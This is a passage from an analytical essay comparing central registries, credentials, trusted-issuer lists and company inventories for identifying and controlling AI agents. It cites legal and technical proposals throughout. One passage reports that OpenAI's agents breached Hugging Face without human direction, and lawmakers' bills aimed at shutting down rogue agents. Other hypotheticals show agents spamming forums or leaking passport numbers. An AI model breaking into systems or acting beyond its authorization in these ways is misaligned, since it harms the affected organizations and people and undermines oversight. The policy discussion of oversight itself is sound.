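Hadfield also answers the objection that private companies can identify agents without the state. Private schemes can set rules for their own members and for the two sides of a transaction, but not for outsiders. For example, if an agent flies a delivery drone into a neighbour's roof, the neighbour has no contract with anyone involved, hasn't seen a credential and doesn't belong to a scheme.

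Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run. A national registry would list each A-corp with its owners and its public keys. An agent would sign a transaction with its private key, and the other party would check the signature against the registry.

This design partly avoids the problem of short-lived agents, because the registry lists the A-corp rather than every program that works for it. If the travel agent starts seventeen copies of itself to compare fares, they can all work under one entry. Much of the argument about registries is about whether to list responsible companies or running agents. A list of companies changes slowly and could build on existing company registers, while a list of running agents would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

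Arbel and colleagues suggest that the registry could also hold each agent's permissions, such as a spending limit of 10,000 dollars and an end date. This would in effect put the contents of a delegation credential in a public database. An advantage is that a cancellation would take effect at the next check. But if Maria's permission were in such a registry, any airline that could read it would know that she was willing to pay 400 euros.

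Supporters of a central registry point to the certificates that browsers use to check websites as evidence that the technology works. The comparison seems to me to support the case against one at least as well. A website sends its certificate to the browser, which checks the signatures against a list of trusted authorities it already has. Many competing authorities issue certificates, and the browser doesn't need to ask a central registry for the website's key.

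#### How far other proposals go

Kolt (2026), another law professor, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that decide very fast and in ways nobody can interpret, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the measures Kolt surveys include a label showing that an agent took part in an activity, real-time logs, and identifiers comparable to business registrations. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes linking each registered agent to a legal person and to the documents that define the agent's authority, so the proposed registry would refer to credentials instead of replacing them.

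The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill that US Senator Mark Warner published in June 2026, also combines the two approaches. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes a plan for a federal registry of trusted agents. The bill would also have NIST identify technical standards for authentication between agents and online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

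Arguments for registration often cite Alan Chan's work with various coauthors, which is more cautious than some of the proposals that cite it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares linking an agent to a person with the licence plates and registries that link cars to drivers. It stresses that the person's identity need not be public, and it leaves open whether there should be a registry of certain agent IDs. The 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments with IDs, mainly for agents that make financial transactions or contact people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites Chan and Hadfield for the point that identity and registration infrastructure for agents doesn't exist yet. This gap is a good reason to build such infrastructure, but it doesn't settle whether there should be one registry or many.

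### Which jobs need a registry?

The arguments are easier to judge one job at a time. In the table, a distributed service is one that many organizations can run separately.

| Job | What the credential supplies | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the issuer's key | The issuer's name | A distributed service, usually a web address where the issuer publishes its keys |
| Decide which issuers to trust | Nothing | A list of trusted issuers, of which there can be several |
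| Check for revocation | An address to check | A distributed service run by or for the issuer |
| Reach a responsible legal person | A link to someone the issuer may have identified | Identity records and a legal process, and a public register if the agent's company is itself a legal person |
| Count or recall agents | Information about one agent | Reports from providers for counts, and preferably a shared list of models or providers for recalls |
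| Deal with agents that present no credential | Nothing | Rules for services and a way to detect agents, which a registry doesn't supply |

#### Finding the issuer's key

Maria's credential identifies her login provider in the "iss" field. Under OpenID Connect, a provider publishes its current public keys at a predictable address on its own website. The airline downloads them once and checks occasionally for new ones. This still relies on domain name registries, but they don't need to know anything about agents.

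#### Deciding which issuers to trust

Existing technology can expose forged, altered and borrowed agent IDs, but an airline that receives an ID must also trust whoever issued it. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper does not address that trust, partly because the social questions are so complex.

A trusted-issuer list can meet this need. The makers of the main browsers decide which certificate authorities their browsers accept. EU countries publish lists of the companies that may issue qualified certificates, and Maria could use one of these certificates to sign her permission. An airline could draw up its own list of perhaps 50 login providers, or a card network could keep one for all the shops that take its cards. Listing 50 companies takes much less work than listing every agent those companies serve, and an airline that dislikes one list can use another.

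A poorly vetted list of agent providers can be worse than none. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy practices. It claimed to verify their policies but often did not check them. Research from 2009 found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, presumably because dubious websites had more use for a badge. If a list of agent providers accepted anyone who paid the fee, the providers on it could likewise be less trustworthy than those left off.

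#### Checking for revocation

Status lists, introspection and the other methods for cancelling a credential don't require a central registry, because each issuer can keep track of its own cancellations and the credential can specify where a service such as an airline should check for them.

A compromised issuer is harder to deal with, because a hacked login provider may keep reporting that all its credentials are valid. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for well-known websites. Browser makers responded by removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. Services that accept agents, such as airlines, would need a similar way to remove an issuer, and each would have to apply the change quickly. Whoever keeps the list of trusted issuers would handle the removal, so it wouldn't require a central registry of agents.

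#### Reaching a responsible legal person

If the agent buys a 600-euro seat, the airline can identify Maria from her account. Maria knows which company made the agent because she installed its app. She can find that company's address in an ordinary company register, so neither she nor the airline has to look up the agent.

This doesn't work if the login provider knows Maria only by an email address. Chan and colleagues point out that existing logins sometimes identify only a pseudonymous internet user, not a particular legal person. For a credential to help in court, the provider must have checked who she is. Banks already check their customers' identities, but free email services generally don't, and people may not want them to.

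The neighbour with the damaged roof is the strongest example in favour of public registration, but a registry helps the neighbour only if there is an identifier to look up. Licence plates work because bystanders can read them. If an agent publishes a fake video of someone without attaching an identifier, the victim can't use the registry to find out who is responsible.

If the agent leaves an identifier that names its issuer, a court can order the issuer to reveal the person who authorized the agent. A law could therefore require issuers to verify their customers and keep the records, without creating a central list. A public registry would still be simpler for the neighbour, who would have one place to ask, and its records would survive if the issuer went bankrupt.

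Registration becomes hard to avoid if agents, or companies run by agents, gain legal personhood, which would let them own property and make contracts. Argentina's Congress is considering such a law, according to Hadfield and colleagues. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) propose testing an "Artificial Intelligence Company" under relaxed rules. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs an AI company, Norm Ai, so Nay may have a commercial interest in the result. Anyone who deals with such an entity needs a public record that it exists, as they would for an ordinary company. Arbel and colleagues think states could extend their company registers to provide one.

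Identifying the person who authorized an agent doesn't settle whether that person is liable for the harm it causes. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that few legal systems hold people responsible for actions they couldn't have foreseen or prevented, and agents are likely to take many such actions.

#### Counting agents

The airline can count the agents that used it, and Maria's login provider can count the agents its customers registered, but neither knows the total number of agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that governments could use statistics based on agent identifiers to learn how widely agents operate in high-risk settings. Providers could report such figures regularly without naming anyone.

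Getting everyone to agree on what counts as one agent would be difficult. In an example by Arbel and colleagues, a user taps "Yes" to a faster internet connection, and an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen. Chan and colleagues attach an ID to each instance, which is roughly one chat session, and treat a regenerated answer as a new instance. If Maria asked for three new answers, the count would go up by three even though she was still using the same app.

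A central registry would have the same problem. A government that wants to know how much money agents spend would probably learn more from card companies' payment records than from a list of agents.

#### Recalling agents

Suppose 2,000 companies have built agents on an AI model with a fault that makes the agents send passport numbers to strangers. If the model runs on its maker's servers, the maker can stop all those agents by no longer serving the model, whether or not anyone registered them. If the companies downloaded the model, the maker can't switch off their copies.

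Credentials can help stop individual agents that misbehave. In a scenario from *IDs for AI Systems*, an agent that recommends films and products malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums. One forum could cancel the agent's access token, but this wouldn't affect its access to other websites. If the agent shows the same ID everywhere, several websites can report it to the company that runs it, and the company can shut it down. This works only if the company responds to the reports.

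If a model turned out to be faulty, each of the 2,000 companies would have to find its affected agents and revoke their credentials. Some companies would be slow, and others might no longer exist. A regulator with an up-to-date registry could cancel all of those agents' registrations at once. The agents could keep running, but services that checked the registry would refuse them.

This is the strongest practical argument for a registry, although the registry could list models instead of agents. In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of the most advanced AI models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested each model, and business customers would have to check that a model was registered before they used it. Hadfield suggests that software might run this check every time it calls a model. If Maria's credential identified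 the model, the airline could compare it with a short list of suspended models. But an agent's operator could lie about the model, and the airline couldn't detect the lie from a signature alone.

Sabin (2026) reported in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a bill in September in response to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. The bill would set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). This goal doesn't by itself require a central registry, because an organization can keep its own inventory and use it to shut down agents on its network.

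An off-switch for many agents is also dangerous, because an intruder who gained control of the registry, or an official who made a mistake, could immediately stop the agents of thousands of legitimate businesses. With separate issuers, the same intrusion or mistake would affect only one issuer's customers.

#### Agents that present no credential

A registry doesn't help with an agent that logs in with Maria's password, because an operator who declines to present a credential can also decline to register. An agent that breaks into a system won't identify itself either. OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack without human direction, and investigators eventually traced them to the company.

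A service can still give agents a reason to present a credential. Chan and colleagues suggest slowing down or restricting agents that don't present an ID, but they don't want services to exclude them completely. The 2025 paper also suggests a separate entrance for agents, perhaps with a simpler interface and higher request limits. An agent might then identify itself to get more done.

These incentives work only if the service can tell agents from people. The usual puzzles and mouse-movement tests are becoming less reliable as AI improves. Stricter checks also inconvenience people. Maria, for example, may have to prove that she isn't an agent whenever she books a flight herself.

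Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why voluntary systems will fall short. Strangers such as the neighbour can't choose which agents affect them. Some agents will present false credentials. Some buyers and sellers want to stay anonymous because their business is illegal. And some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with, because checks cost money and may turn away customers.

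Their remedy would require agents that take economically important actions to register and present credentials. Businesses would have to check those credentials or share liability for harm the agents cause. Their paper also describes a lighter version for finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

The four reasons make a good case for legal duties but a weaker one for a registry. A law could require airlines to ask every agent for a credential from an approved issuer. Such a law would deal with wilful ignorance about as well as a duty to consult a central registry, and neither law would do much about two criminals who both want to avoid attention.

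### Designs between the two extremes

#### Publishing client details at a web address

Under ordinary OAuth, a program registers with each authorization server before it can ask for permission. This works for one photo printer and one photo site, but 1,000 travel programs working with 500 airlines and hotels would need up to 500,000 registrations.

The OAuth group has been developing an alternative called Client ID Metadata Document, which MCP has supported since its November 2025 version. The travel company publishes one document about its program, and the document's web address serves as the program's identifier:

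```
PUBLISHED ON THE TRAVEL COMPANY'S WEBSITE
{
  "client_id": "web address of this document",
  "client_name": "Travel Agent Program",
  "redirect_uris": ["address that receives Maria's approval"],
  "jwks_uri": "address of the program's public keys"
}
```

When the program asks for permission to book, the airline's authorization server downloads the document and checks that "client_id" matches the address it came from. The server can then show Maria the program's name and web domain, and it sends her approval only to an address listed in the document. Each of the 1,000 companies needs one document, and none of the companies has to register with an airline in advance.

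This removes the need for most prior registration, but it doesn't give the airline a reason to trust the company, because anyone can buy a web domain and publish a convincing document. If the travel company goes out of business and somebody else buys its domain, the new owner can publish new keys under the old identifier. The document also describes the program as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish Maria's copy of the agent from anyone else's. An agent on her laptop may not even have a website to publish on.

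#### Agent providers as trust anchors

A trust anchor is the party whose signature a service accepts without further proof. The company that runs an agent is an obvious candidate. The simple ID system in Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper has the company assign an identifier in two parts, one for the system and one for the instance:

```
travel-agent-v4:session-88213
```

The travel company would link its agent's ID to a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created. If the travel agent started a payment agent, an investigator could trace the payment agent back to the travel agent. The airline would only have to decide whether to trust the travel company, and it could then recognize all of the company's agents.

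The drawback is that the company supplies the evidence about its own product and has little reason to keep a thorough list of incidents that might scare off customers. The arrangement also favours large AI companies, which airlines will recognize, over small ones and people who run their own agents. The paper suggests a free automated service for those users, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. Such a service could show that the same agent had come back, but not that anyone had vetted it.

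South and colleagues suggest that model vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could become OpenID Providers. This would also give the vendors a commercially valuable position between their users and every shop, airline and bank that the agents visit.

#### Third-party registries with pseudonyms

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a design from an August workshop where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards groups and regulators discussed infrastructure for agents. Their article appeared in a magazine funded by the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group that Hendrycks directs.

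Maria's agent would register with a private company and receive a different pseudonym for each service. The registry would know that the pseudonyms belonged to her. It would also hold a profile of the agent, including its AI model, its provider, what it may do and who approved that. The airline could then choose how much to check:

- It could ignore the agent's identity, which might be reasonable for a fare search.
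- It could confirm that the pseudonym is registered, so that somebody can trace the agent later.
- It could ask for parts of the profile, such as the agent's authority to spend money, before it sells a seat.

A neutral party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process. This design needs no new law or government body, and it can use credentials that already exist. It avoids a single database of everyone's agents, but each registry would still be a target.

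The airline would have to decide which registries to trust, so it would again need a list of trusted issuers. Private registries might also compete for customers by asking fewer questions, as TRUSTe's history suggests. Checks are optional, so businesses that prefer not to know can skip them. Hadfield's argument from six months earlier, that private schemes can't protect outsiders, also applies here. The workshop's design makes more sense as a first step that a later law could build on than as a full substitute for public registration.

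In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a voluntary registry on a blockchain, a shared database that no single company controls. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, and standard registration adds legal protections as a reason to join. Full registration also requires somebody to deposit a bond and agree to a procedure for resolving disputes. The bond sets money aside for victims, which none of the other designs does. If the travel company had posted a 10,000-euro bond, Maria might recover her 600 euros from it without a lawsuit.

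Arbel and colleagues think blockchain is the wrong tool for a registry of agents, because its designers wanted to avoid government involvement and let users stay anonymous, while the registry should do the opposite. Ordinary databases would be enough. Werbach hopes the registry will produce enough information for insurers to cover agents, and that the insurance market will keep the system going without government mandates. That may work for businesses that need insurance, but not for scammers, who have no use for it.

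#### A ceiling in the company's own inventory

Vault, a product from HashiCorp that companies use to protect passwords and keys, shows what a registry can do inside one organization. HashiCorp's *Agent registry* describes a record for each agent that includes a ceiling, the most the agent may do when it acts for somebody else:

```
allowed = user's own permissions ∩ agent's ceiling
```

Suppose Maria's employer lets her book travel, approve expenses and read salary records, and sets the AI travel agent's ceiling at booking travel and reading the office calendar. When the agent acts for her, it may book travel but not read salary records, because that is above its ceiling. It may read the calendar only if she may too. If nobody has set a ceiling, Vault refuses every request the agent makes on someone's behalf. By default, Vault also stops an agent from using its user's permissions to raise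 its own ceiling.

An inventory lets an employer set a limit for all of its staff at once, which Maria's credential can't do because it shows only what she agreed to. If she carelessly lets the agent do everything she may do, the company's limit still holds. Credentials and inventories work well together, and neither requires a list outside the company.

The ceiling has no effect at an airline that doesn't use the employer's copy of Vault. It also applies only when the agent acts for a person, so an agent acting under its own identity has whatever permissions the company gave it directly. HashiCorp sells the registry as part of Vault's paid Enterprise version, and the company's own documentation includes no measurements of how well the feature works. The field naming the person or team responsible for an agent is optional, so a company could register every agent and still not know whom to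 call when one misbehaves.
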